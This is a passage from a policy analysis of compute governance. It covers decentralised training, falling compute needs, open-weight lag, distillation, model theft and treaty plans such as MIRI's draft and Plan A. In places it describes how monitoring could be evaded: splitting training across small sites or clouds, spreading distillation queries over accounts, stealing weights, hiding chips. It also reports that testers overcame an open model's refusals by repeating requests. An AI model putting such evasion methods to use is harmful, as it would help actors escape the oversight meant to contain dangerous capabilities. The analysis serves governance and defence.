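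Low-communication methods do not reduce the number of chips a training run needs. They may increase it, because averaging wastes some of the work. A monitor who tracks chips from the factory would still have to find as many chips, but in more places. A monitor who relies on satellite images would be affected more, because large buildings, cooling towers and substations would no longer be reliable signs of a large run.

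Single-site thresholds have the same weakness. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, warns that developers may spread out their hardware to escape registration and monitoring. Rahman's recommended countermeasures include chip tracking, whistleblowing, forensic accounting and limits on a cluster's memory as well as its speed. Most of these do not depend on the size of any one site. Regulators could also count all the chips one owner controls across sites, and cloud companies could compare records to find a customer who has split a training run between them.

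These changes matter most for training runs of intermediate size, which used to require a conspicuous site and may not in future. Anyone training a frontier model would still struggle to hide the purchases it requires. A small biological model already fits in one ordinary building, so its developer gains little from using several.

Epoch AI points out that rules aimed at data centres cannot reliably stop the training of any model small enough for a decentralised network to train without one. Judging by Covenant-72B, the limit for such networks is currently about 5 × 10^23 FLOP of training compute. A network as large as folding@home could raise it to as much as 2 × 10^25, twice the European threshold. Covenant-72B's developers released its parameters for anyone to download. If a later network did the same with a dangerous model, closing the network afterwards would not remove the copies already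 downloaded.

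## Reaching dangerous capability with less computing power

Pooling chips over the internet is only one way around a shortage of compute. The compute needed for a given capability is also falling, and some actors may not need to train a large model at all. They could download, steal, or imitate one, run a weaker model for longer, or build a small model for a single dangerous purpose.

### Why capabilities spread while the leaders stay ahead

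Better algorithms and cheaper chips let developers train a better model each year for the same money. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, call one result the access effect, which is that more actors can reach a given level of performance. They also describe a performance effect, in which every actor, including the richest, can get better performance from the same budget.

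Suppose a leader can train a model with 10^26 FLOP and a smaller actor can train one with 10^24, and new methods then make training ten times as efficient. The same amounts of computing power now achieve what 10^27 and 10^25 FLOP would have achieved with the old methods. The leader is still ahead by a factor of 100, but if a dangerous capability used to take 10^25 FLOP, the smaller actor can now reach it.

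The leaders have also raised their spending faster than others and increasingly keep their best algorithms secret, which can widen the gap. Pilz and colleagues see an exception for tasks where performance has a ceiling. Computers have read handwritten digits with over 99 percent accuracy since the early 2000s, so nobody can get far ahead at that task. Some dangerous capabilities may have a similar ceiling. If a model already gives attackers all the help they can use, a better one benefits the leaders only if it helps with defence. They might use it to find and fix software flaws before attackers with weaker models exploit them. This may not work in biology, since even a very good model might not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one.

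### How soon a capability falls below a threshold

Let C₀ be the compute that a capability requires today, and g the factor by which training efficiency improves each year. After t years the capability requires C₀ ÷ g^t. It reaches a lower level C₁ when g^t = C₀ ÷ C₁, which gives

t = ln(C₀/C₁) ÷ ln(g)

The table starts from a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today, the level of California's threshold.

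| Compute level C₁ | What it corresponds to | Years if g = 3 | Years if g = 10 | Years if g = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | The European threshold | 2.1 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 10^24 FLOP | About 390 H100s for 100 days | 4.2 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| 10^23 FLOP | About 39 H100s for 100 days | 6.3 | 3.0 | 1.7 |

Legislators who lowered a threshold tenfold would gain about two years at the slowest of these rates and less than seven months at the fastest.

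The dollar cost of reaching a given capability falls faster than the compute required, because chips improve too. Pilz and colleagues cite a finding that the computing power a dollar buys grows 1.4-fold a year, doubling about every two years. Combined with threefold yearly progress in algorithms, this cuts the cost of training about 4.2-fold each year, or a hundredfold in 3.2 years. Kembery cites a similar projection from the Center for a New American Security, in which the cost of a given capability falls about a thousandfold in five years.

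As training needs less compute, developers can reach a dangerous capability without notifying anyone or breaking a rule. Their training runs become too small to require notice, and the cloud company sees only ordinary jobs. Monitors can at least measure the trend by recording how little compute new models need to match old ones.

### Why estimates of progress differ so much

The estimate of threefold yearly progress comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which covers models from 2012 to 2023 and only the first stage of training. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute in Berkeley, covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes the later stages. It estimates yearly progress at 16- to 60-fold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews these and other estimates. It gives a best guess of tenfold,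 with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold.

One way to estimate g is to choose a level of capability and plot over time the least compute anyone has used to reach it. Few models have both a known training compute and comparable test scores, so a single pair can distort the result. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute. The difference probably shows only that one company trained less efficiently than the other, but treating it as a month's progress would give a rate of 5^12, or more than 200 million-fold, a year.

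The alternative is to fit a statistical model to many AI models at once, which requires assumptions about how compute, time and capability are related. The 2024 study incorrectly assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given date, and a later critique calculated that the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower.

The studies also differ in what they count. When a company distils a small model from a large one, most estimates include only the small model's compute, which makes the efficiency gain look very large. This is a flaw when forecasting the frontier, but it may be appropriate for monitoring, because a smaller actor can also learn from an existing model. The higher estimates are therefore more relevant to how fast a fixed capability spreads than to how fast the leaders advance. They may still be too high, since developers tune models to do well on the tests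 that researchers use to measure progress.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

Some of this progress may be out of reach for developers with little compute. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for an estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models, changed one component at a time and measured how much compute each change saved. Together, the changes accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Improvements they knew only from other studies multiplied that by less than ten, leaving most of the gain unexplained.

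They then compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older one, at several sizes. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating these results to the larger models of 2023 gave a total gain of 3,360-fold. Most of it came from the switch to Transformers and from a better balance between model size and training data, both of which help more at larger scale. For a run of only 10^16 FLOP, total progress over the whole period might have been just 20-fold, or 1.3-fold a year. At that rate, the drop from 10^26 to 10^24 FLOP would take 17 years.

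This is less reassuring for monitors than it sounds. One H100 performs 10^16 operations in about half a minute. The large models in the calculation took 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which an actor with a few hundred chips can exceed in a day or two. Such an actor is small compared with OpenAI but large enough to have received nearly all the gains the study describes.

The finding matters more for future progress, because an actor who stays at 10^24 FLOP will benefit less from new gains if they keep depending on ever larger runs. The 3,360-fold total works out to 2.1-fold a year, even with the growth in compute over that period. At that rate, the compute needed for a given capability would take 6.2 years to fall from 10^26 to 10^24 FLOP, and an actor whose compute did not grow might have to wait longer.

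The result is uncertain because the experiments used models with at most 29 million parameters, and the extrapolation covers several orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues also did not test better data or the later stages of training, where much recent progress may have come from. Epoch AI notes that capabilities improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, which better data would explain more easily than scale. The 2024 study had also looked for scale-dependent gains and found them negligible, but its historical data could not separate the effects of methods and compute well because developers changed both at the same time.

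*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that past progress favoured large training runs, but suggests that developers may have found methods suited to large runs because they were scaling up. If so, a limit on training runs could lead researchers to look for methods that work at small scale, which would weaken the limit. Some plans therefore restrict research as well as compute.

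### Cheaper answers are not cheaper training

In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had fallen about 13-fold a year. It would be a mistake to use this figure as g, because it measures the cost of running a model, and the price of an answer also falls when chips get cheaper, companies compete harder or engineers find faster ways to run a finished model.

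*The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates that the price of a token falls 10- to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. Its own analysis covered only open models, to reduce the effect of competition, and divided out the falling price of hardware. That left about threefold progress a year in algorithms, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). Lower token prices help people who already have a capable model, and many do, because they can download one.

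### Downloading a model

Epoch AI calculated that from January to May 2026, leading open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points, on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The four months is the time since a closed model first reached the open model's score. Open models would need almost seven months to gain the 8 points and reach the score of the best closed model of the day, if they improved at the 14 points a year that Epoch AI found for the frontier.

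The measured lag between open and closed models also depends on the test. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, used another combined index and found that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched a closed model 3.4 months older. *How far behind are open models?* put the lag at four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Some open models apparently do better on familiar tests than on new ones.

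*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), compares open-weight and closed models on hacking, a capability that is dangerous in itself. On 70 short tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company's network, it got as far as a model almost seven months older. The lag had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of six to seven months for the next version, GLM-5.3, measured in October 2026. The American testers at CAISI rated GLM-5.2 as probably the strongest open-weight model for hacking at its release, but well below the best closed American models.

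The lag does not shrink steadily. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up?* describes a cycle in which a leading company moves ahead with an advance, such as reasoning models, until others work out how to copy it. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, came third on a widely used index a day after it was announced.

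Training such models has not always required much compute. Epoch AI estimates that training took 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, and 5.8 × 10^24 for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released the next month. Both figures are below the European threshold and less than a third of the compute used to train GPT-4, released in 2023, yet both models score at least 20 points higher than GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index. The best models that fit on a home computer's graphics chip lag the frontier by a year or less, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*.

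Anyone can see that a developer has released an open model, and evaluators can test it, but none of them can see what people do with it on their own machines. AISI's testers met few refusals and overcame those by repeating the request. Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at about $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes. Oversight before release also has gaps, because the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing hacking risks does not cover open models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

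Someone who relies on downloadable models stays behind the frontier by the lag between closed models and downloadable ones. For a given dangerous capability, that lag is the time defenders have to prepare after a closed model first shows it. AISI describes its own figures this way.

### Learning from a stronger model's answers

A developer can also copy abilities from a closed model by distillation. The developer sends the model many questions, collects the answers and trains a smaller model to produce similar ones. The answers may include worked reasoning, which teaches the smaller model more than final results alone would.

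DeepSeek did this with its own reasoning model, R1, and several smaller models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares the results on GPQA, an exam of difficult science questions. R1 scored 71.5 percent, a distilled model with 32 billion parameters 62.1 percent, and one with 1.5 billion only 33.8 percent. According to Epoch AI, about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1. With the formula 6ND, one pass over that much text with the 32-billion-parameter model takes

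6 × (32 × 10^9) × (4 × 10^9) ≈ 7.7 × 10^20 FLOP

Eight H100s could do this in about four days. The figure excludes the training of the original small model, but anyone can download that.

On narrow tests such as mathematics, distillation can reduce the compute needed by a factor of a hundred or more. Across a broad range of abilities, Epoch AI thinks the reduction is more likely a few-fold, and doubts that distillation could close a tenfold gap in compute. Distilled models often have less factual knowledge, and developers still need large-scale reinforcement learning to make a model reason well in many settings. A company also cannot overtake a rival just by training on the rival's answers. These limits matter less to someone who wants one dangerous ability, because distillation saves the most compute on narrow abilities.

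A company is best placed to detect when others are copying its model, because it sees the questions they send. By April 2026, Anthropic had accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens this way. Google has also long complained of the practice, according to Fast Company Middle East.

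Someone who needed only 4 billion tokens would be taking a twenty-fifth of what MiniMax may have taken, and could spread the questions over many accounts or several companies. Each company might then see only modest use. The companies would have to share information about suspicious accounts to detect the pattern, much as cloud companies would to catch a divided training run. Leading companies can also withhold their best models or sell them only to selected customers. These measures don't help if the stronger model is open-weight, because the person distilling it can generate the answers in private.

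### Stealing a model

Only theft could bring a smaller actor level with the frontier overnight. The parameters of the largest open-weight models take up about a terabyte, according to Barnett, and a one-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer that in just over two hours. During training, developers keep copies of the model on many chips and regularly save more, so there are many places to steal from. An insider could take a copy, or the developer could secretly keep one it had promised to delete, and nobody yet knows how to prove that every copy of a model is gone.

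Unless the thief stole again, their advantage would fade as the leaders released better models, but a stolen model that was already dangerous would remain so.

The developer's own security staff are the most likely to notice the theft, perhaps from an unusual transfer of data. If they miss it, monitors who watch training won't detect it either, because the thief doesn't need to train a model and needs only a few chips to run the stolen one. Barnett thinks authorities might still stop a stolen model from spreading if only a small group had it, but they would find it very hard to confirm that nobody had made another copy.

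### Running a weaker model for longer

Extra computation at inference can make up for some missing training. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the change from conventional to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, was worth as much as ten times more compute in the first stage of training. The extra computation at inference is needed again for every answer.

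Attacking a single target can cost little. AISI allowed each model 100 million tokens per attempt at its simulated network attack. An attempt cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. If a model had a 1 percent chance of succeeding on each independent attempt, 300 attempts would give it about a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Those attempts would cost about $14,000 with GLM-5.2.

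A model often fails repeatedly at the same point, so real attempts are not independent. In AISI's 32-step simulation, GLM-5.2 kept up with a leading closed model until step 11 and then stalled. Repetition works best where success is easy to check. A program can test thousands of attempted hacks automatically, but checking a biological design may take weeks in a laboratory.

If the user rents access to a closed model, the company that runs it can read the requests and see the repeated attempts. A cloud provider that only rents out chips would see that they were running inference, as much of its hardware already does. If the user owns the chips, nobody else would see the activity. Barnett notes that if dangerous results required very large amounts of inference, only large clusters could produce them, and monitors may already be watching those. The prices in AISI's tests suggest that some hacking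 tasks don't require that much inference.

### Small biological models

Pilz and colleagues think most dangerous capabilities will probably appear first in large general-purpose models, but they make an exception for specialised biological models. Their example is AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. It took about 10^20 FLOP to train, a thousandth of what OpenAI used for GPT-3 in the same year. One H100 running at 30 percent of its top speed could do that much arithmetic in four days.

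AlphaFold is a valuable research tool, but Pilz and colleagues worry that related models, such as ones that predict how a virus's proteins interact with those of its host, could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. The revoked American threshold for biological models was a thousand times too high to cover a model of AlphaFold's size. A threshold low enough to cover it would apply to almost anyone with a good graphics chip, including many medical researchers.

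Such a model would not bring its owner any closer to the frontier of general AI, and its predictions alone would not be enough to make a weapon. The owner would still need suitable data, biological expertise and a laboratory. Compute monitoring would almost certainly miss the training run, but these other needs offer better chances of detection. An institution that holds restricted data on pathogens can check who asks for it, colleagues may notice what a researcher is working on, and companies that make DNA to order can check what customers buy.

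### Could a smaller actor make the breakthrough first?

So far, smaller actors have mostly followed the leaders, but one of them might discover a much more efficient way to train models. Epoch AI points out that a developer with little compute has more to gain from a risky idea that would save a lot of it, while a leader loses far more if an experiment fails in a giant training run. DeepSeek, for example, developed new methods for handling a model's memory and for reinforcement learning while it had much less compute than its American rivals.

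The advance would have to be large, but one of about that size has happened before. In 100 days, 300 H100s could do about 1/85 of the computation that Epoch AI tentatively estimates went into training GPT-5. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the Transformer was about 77 times as efficient as the LSTM at the scale of 2017 models, and more at larger scales. Another advance of that size, if it worked as well on a few hundred chips, could in principle let their owner train a model close to GPT-5, which was at the frontier in August 2025.

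The leaders are likely to make such discoveries first, as Google did with the Transformer and OpenAI did with reasoning models. Testing ideas takes a lot of compute, and AI companies use more of it for experiments than for final training runs. If the best methods look unimpressive at small scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found, a small developer may discard them. The leaders also attract more talent. OpenAI and Anthropic pay early-career researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, after adjusting for the cost of living.

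A leader can also copy a smaller rival's discovery and apply it with far more compute. This happens quickly when the rival publishes, as DeepSeek usually does. Otherwise it takes longer, but researchers change jobs and talk, and news that something is possible encourages others to try. A small academic team with limited information came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release. Once a company understands a method, it may still need about three months for a new training run.

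DeepSeek's history supports both sides. Its R1 model came close to OpenAI's o1 on some benchmarks within months. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and guesses that o1 took ten times as much. That was a large gain in efficiency, but OpenAI had made the breakthrough and DeepSeek was catching up. DeepSeek did not take the lead afterwards either. In December 2025 its V3.2 model scored about 146 on Epoch AI's index, while OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released ten days later, scored about 154. DeepSeek was also far from the smallest kind of actor. Training R1 on 300 H100s would have taken more than 500 days.

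An actor with a few hundred chips is therefore unlikely to take the lead through a discovery, and even less likely to keep it. But when the leaders copy the discovery, they protect only their lead. If a new method let a small group train a dangerous model, the group would still have that model after every large company had adopted the method and used it to train better ones.

Records of chips and cloud use would show at most an ordinary small training run. Colleagues and former employees might know that the group had found something, and other researchers might guess it if the group suddenly stopped publishing. An unexpectedly good model from a small developer would be a clearer sign, but outsiders would see it only if the developer released the model or sold access to it.

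## Complete monitoring plans and what they cost

Each kind of monitoring misses some routes to a dangerous model, so several groups have designed complete systems that combine different kinds. The designers disagree most about how to respond as the compute needed for a given capability falls. Governments could monitor ever smaller groups of chips, slow the research that makes training more efficient, or concentrate on keeping chips from terrorists. They could also let capabilities spread and prepare for the consequences.

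### A ban on large training runs

The strictest detailed plan comes from MIRI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) contains a draft treaty to halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Scher and colleagues fear that people would lose control of such a system, and want the halt to last until researchers know how to build one safely, which could take decades. People could keep using today's models during the halt.

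The United States and China would lead the coalition. Under the draft's example figures, nobody could train a model with more than 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the European threshold. Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, but smaller runs would not. Any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalent chips (16 cost about $500,000 in 2025) would have to be in a monitored facility. At first, inspectors would have continuous physical access to those chips.

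At 30 percent of top speed, 16 H100s would reach the banned level after

10^24 ÷ (16 × 10^15 × 0.3) ≈ 2.1 × 10^8 seconds

or 6.6 years. One unmonitored cluster therefore poses little threat to the upper limit. It could pass the lower one in 24 days, though, so its owner could complete a run that needs approval without asking for it. Someone could also link 24 such clusters with the low-communication methods that decentralised networks use, and reach 10^24 FLOP in 100 days. The chips would cost about $12 million, and an inspector who came across one of the sites would find a legal number of them.

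The draft agreement would still restrict smaller actors more than any current law does. An unmonitored cluster would need about eight months to reach 10^23 FLOP, the threshold the United States set for biological models and later revoked, but it could match AlphaFold's training compute in six hours. Distilling DeepSeek's R1 into a model with 32 billion parameters takes about 8 × 10^20 FLOP, less than a tenth of the level at which monitoring starts. The agreement would mainly prevent new large models, and would do less to limit what people can make from the ones they have already downloaded.

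Scher and colleagues think the ban would have to be global. If the United States stopped alone, they expect the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the two countries stopped together without enforcing the ban elsewhere, another actor would probably catch up in a couple of years. The coalition would offer other states security and access to AI infrastructure, and impose sanctions and visa bans on those that refused. If these measures failed, members could disrupt a dangerous project directly.

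The frontier normally moves away from smaller actors as the leaders buy more chips. Under a ban of this kind, it would stay still, so keeping smaller actors from the frontier would be the same task as keeping them from any other fixed level of capability. That task would get harder as algorithms improved.

### Limits on research

The treaty would therefore restrict research as well. If training becomes ten times as efficient each year, Epoch AI's best guess, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take 10^24 in two years. If restrictions reduced progress to 1.5-fold a year, the same fall would take

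ln(100) ÷ ln(1.5) ≈ 11 years

Scher and colleagues would ban research that advances frontier AI or makes the agreement harder to verify, with exceptions for safe, narrow uses such as self-driving cars. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to such research, few enough for interviews, whistleblower programmes and intelligence agencies to cover. Inspectors would also check that approved training runs use only known methods, because an unfamiliar algorithm would suggest that someone had done forbidden research.

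This is probably the hardest part of the treaty to verify. A researcher can have an idea without any chips and test it on a cluster too small to need monitoring. The number of people to watch may also be a poor guide in the future, since AI systems already do a growing share of research.

People also disagree about whether governments should keep discoveries secret or publish them. Some of the debate took place under the launch post for *AI 2040: Plan A*, a rival plan from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. One reader wanted to restrict advanced AI knowledge to researchers with security clearances and make spreading it a crime, as with nuclear weapons research. A defender of Plan A replied that such limits on speech would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI is safe. Another participant pointed out that if the American and Chinese governments both knew of a very efficient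 algorithm, each could secretly use it. Secrecy would thus do more to stop smaller actors than to stop the states that kept the secret.

Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* proposes a milder form of openness, in which employees of leading companies press their employers to publish more about the science of AI and its general capabilities, as OpenAI did for GPT-3 in 2020. Outside experts could then forecast what is coming. But a detailed training recipe would also help someone with a few hundred chips.

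### A rising ceiling with open research

Plan A is a scenario describing what its designers think governments should do. In it, the United States and China make a deal shortly before an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI systems rapidly improve AI. The deal delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the two governments would send new chips only to licensed customers. They would also locate existing chips and move them to registered data centres that the other side could audit. They would set a ceiling on AI capability and raise it together. In the mid-2030s they would pause at about the level of the best human experts and use those systems to work out how to make more advanced ones safe.

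Companies would also have to publish their research. *AI 2040 transparency plan*, one of the plan's supplements, describes separate data centres for developing models and for running them. Nearly all code and algorithms from the development centres would be public, but model weights and much of the training data would stay inside. Outgoing information would be limited to about one megabyte a second, and a copy of everything that left would be public.

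How long it would take to steal a model at the permitted rate depends on the model's size. The largest open-weight models today take up about a terabyte, which a thief using the whole connection could copy in 12 days. Astral Codex Ten says the theft would take decades, but that would be true only for a model several hundred times larger. For smaller ones, security would depend on someone noticing the theft in the public copy.

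Plan A treats smaller actors very differently than MIRI's treaty does. It would limit how far the frontier advances and let smaller actors work there under supervision. Anyone could buy computing time in the development centres and have the same access as researchers at the leading companies. Other countries would receive data centres and a share of the compute. Astral Codex Ten reports a prediction that by 2035 about ten companies, in three to six countries, would each have at least a quarter as much compute as the leader.

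It would deal with particular dangers by controlling how people use the models. For example, a data centre would have to keep logs when a customer used AI for research relevant to engineered pandemics. Most other uses could stay private, although fully private use would be limited to models behind the frontier. From 2030, companies could no longer train new open-weight models. Governments wouldn't search for the old ones, so someone with a dangerous model from before 2030 could keep running it without these controls.

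Publication would also help secret projects. In *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, one of the plan's authors compares three levels of openness. The estimates assume that half of AI progress comes from algorithms and data and half from training compute. If 67 percent of the first half leaked, along with 10 percent of the second through stolen weights, a secret project could use

0.5 × 67% + 0.5 × 10% ≈ 38%

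of all progress. The table gives the results for each level.

| Level of openness | Algorithmic progress that leaks | All progress that a secret project could use | Safety-relevant information that outsiders get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies publish nearly all research | 67% | 38% | 90% |
| Isolated auditors and researchers publish redacted reports | 47% | 24% | 40% |
| Isolated auditors and researchers reveal almost nothing | 14% | 7% | 0% |

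The supplement calls its leakage figures very rough guesses. The plan's designers chose the most open version because they worry more about bad regulation than about secret projects. Someone mainly worried about a small group with a biological model might choose differently, because such a group could use a published method without needing a large secret data centre.

### How much compute could stay hidden

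Astral Codex Ten reports that the designers expect the two governments to find 98.5 percent of existing chips. The missing 1.5 percent is a reasonable upper figure. The plan's supplement on secret projects, as quoted in a discussion under *Additional research for Plan A*, instead estimates how much of the world's AI compute China could hide when the deal begins without the United States getting clear evidence. Its 80 percent confidence range is 0.1 to 1.4 percent, with a middle estimate of about 0.5 percent.

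Astral Codex Ten also says that the United States could be confident of having at least 98.5 percent of China's chips under audit. On the supplement's figures, the audit would probably be much less complete. The plan assumes that China has only about 8 percent of the world's compute before the deal, so half a percent of the world total would be about 6 percent of China's chips, and 1.4 percent would be more than 17 percent.

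The middle estimate is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, because the scenario expects the world to have far more chips by then. Those chips could perform 3.9 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days at 30 percent of top speed, roughly 60 times Epoch AI's tentative estimate for GPT-5. The plan's defenders point out that this figure does not account for later detection. They also expect the hidden project to be far behind the monitored ones. According to Astral Codex Ten, they calculate that it would need more than a decade to reach its own intelligence explosion. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* still puts the risk of a secret project overtaking the deal, or being on course to, at about 20 percent.

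Those estimates are for a state that prepares for a year. A smaller actor would probably hide far fewer chips, but might not need many. A system that found 99.99 percent of the same world total could miss 30,000 H100-equivalents, enough to repeat Llama 3.1-405B's training run twice in 100 days. An actor with that many chips would be nowhere near the frontier of the 2030s, but might be well past a dangerous level of capability.

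### Dry tinder

The main criticism of Plan A is about what would happen if the deal failed. Tom Davidson makes it in *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. Plan A slows the development of algorithms but lets compute keep growing. Davidson compares the growing stock of chips to dry tinder, which is harmless until a fire reaches it.

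In the scenario, compute grows about 100-fold between 2030 and 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. Its designers estimate that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. If compute has grown by a factor K, the process is faster by

5^(log₁₀ K)

For K = 100 that is 25 times, and for K = 10,000 it is 625 times. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

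Banned techniques would also accumulate. Companies would have to publish algorithms that regulators then banned, so anyone who broke the deal could use all of them at once. In AI Futures' scenario, for example, researchers come close to a system that keeps learning after its release. The news immediately spreads around the world and would greatly help any secret project.

As more companies and countries gathered chips and learned the banned techniques, more of them could make a sudden jump in secret. A government that suspected a rival was about to jump would have a reason to jump first. Bringing smaller actors to the frontier would therefore increase the number of actors able to start a crisis.

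Plan A proposes mutually assured compute destruction. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and China would build its own in Canada. Each country's chips would also stop running without regular permission from the other. If the deal broke down, both would lose most of their chips and fall back on smaller reserves, with the ratio between the two countries' compute close to what it was before the deal.

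Davidson doubts that this would work. A government would have to detect a violation and destroy the data centres almost at once, because a delay of a few days could be fatal, and it would have to be willing to act. In nuclear deterrence, each side holds back because the other would retaliate. Here the government that discovers cheating would have to destroy the cheater's data centres knowing that it would lose its own. It would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by the 2030s might make up most of the economy. The American government has already loosened chip export controls under pressure from Nvidia, and the pressure against such destruction would be far greater.

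More participants would make the threat less reliable. If Europe caught up, some of its data centres would be within China's reach and some within America's. The United States could no longer destroy them all by itself, and China and Europe could cheat together.

*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* defends the plan but accepts that extra compute could make a failed deal worse than no deal. It cites a co-author's estimate that an international slowdown has about a 50 percent chance of breaking down or seriously degrading within ten years, or about 7 percent a year. But it prefers progress that depends on chips, because chips can be guarded and algorithms leak easily. It also argues that extra compute would let companies use safer but less efficient methods.

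A reader commenting on *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* on the forum LessWrong objected that some research, such as an experiment that must run for a week, takes time however many chips are available. If a tenth of the year's work consisted of such waiting, speeding up the rest 625-fold would still leave the work taking about 37 days, which would give the other side longer to react. Nobody knows how much waiting is unavoidable, and much of the disagreement depends on the answer.

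Davidson's alternative is to stop building chips and factories and let algorithms improve slowly. This would reduce the danger of a sudden jump by a large company or a state, but Davidson concedes that better algorithms would probably reach secret projects. A small group benefits more from a better algorithm than from chips it cannot get. Davidson suggests that developers favour methods that work only at large scale. *Additional research for Plan A* accepts that a version of the plan based on limiting compute could address the criticism and might be easier to enforce.

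### Keeping chips from terrorists

Another strategy from 2025 relies on deterrence between the superpowers and applies strict controls mainly to everyone else. Its central idea is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which a state that tries to dominate through AI can expect rivals to sabotage its project. To keep deterrence stable, states would announce in advance how they would respond to each step, build data centres far from cities and let one another see what happens inside them.

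Deterrence is unlikely to work on a terrorist group with no data centre to lose. For such groups, the strategy relies on controls modelled on those for nuclear material and the ingredients of chemical weapons. Governments would keep track of high-end chips, protect model weights from theft and build safeguards into models. Superpowers that agree on nothing else about AI could support this, since none of them wants terrorists to have dangerous models.

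This plan targets fixed dangerous capabilities and leaves the race at the frontier largely alone. That makes it politically easier than a treaty that stops the leaders, but the leaders would keep producing new capabilities that others could later copy. The comparison with nuclear material is also weaker for small quantities. A bomb needs a certain amount of uranium or plutonium, and better software doesn't reduce that amount much. But the number of chips needed for a given model keeps falling, and a group that downloads an open-weight model needs very few.

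### Preparing for the spread

The remaining approach is to accept that dangerous capabilities will spread, and to use the time before they do to build defences. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, has argued for this. Software companies could use the best models to find and repair flaws before weaker models can exploit them. Governments could watch for new diseases, improve vaccine production and require DNA suppliers to check their customers.

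These defences would work against people whom compute monitoring misses, such as someone who stole a model or trained a small biological one, and defenders wouldn't need to know who the attacker is. But the defences may not be ready in time. Open-weight models have recently matched closed models' hacking ability within months, and repairing old software or building a vaccine factory can take longer. Séb Krier, a critic of Plan A who formerly worked for the British government, generally prefers trial and error but thinks precautions are justified for a few risks, such as biosecurity.

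Monitoring and defence can support each other. If a capability would normally spread in six months and a defence takes a year to prepare, monitoring that delays the spread by six months is enough, even if it cannot stop it. The plans differ in how much they rely on such a delay.

| Plan | Who monitors | Main restriction | Smaller actors |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's treaty | A coalition led by the United States and China, with inspectors and intelligence agencies | No training above 10^24 FLOP, and limits on research | They face the same limits as the leaders and may not run more than 16 H100-equivalents unmonitored |
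| AI 2040: Plan A | The United States and China audit each other, and the public sees most research | A rising ceiling on capability, and no new open-weight models | They can work near the frontier in supervised data centres |
| Deterrence with nonproliferation | Rival states watch each other and track chips | No chips or dangerous models for terrorists | States rely on deterrence, while terrorists face strict controls |
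| Defence against spread | Software companies, DNA suppliers and health authorities watch for attacks | Few limits on training | They may obtain the capability but find it harder to cause harm |

### What governments could not undo

Delay would make every chip-based plan harder to carry out. Barnett's two conditions for training thresholds were that advanced models need large, monitored clusters and that smaller runs are harmless. Unregistered chips, training across scattered sites and better algorithms can each undermine these conditions, and a leaked model bypasses them completely.

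Governments could reverse some of this. Inspectors can remove chips from an undeclared site, and the chips wear out in any case. A new chip factory outside the agreement would be harder to deal with, but it is large and needs specialised machines. But nobody can withdraw a published training method, and Barnett warns that nobody can be sure of recovering every copy of a leaked model. These two losses matter most for smaller actors, who can use either without building anything conspicuous.

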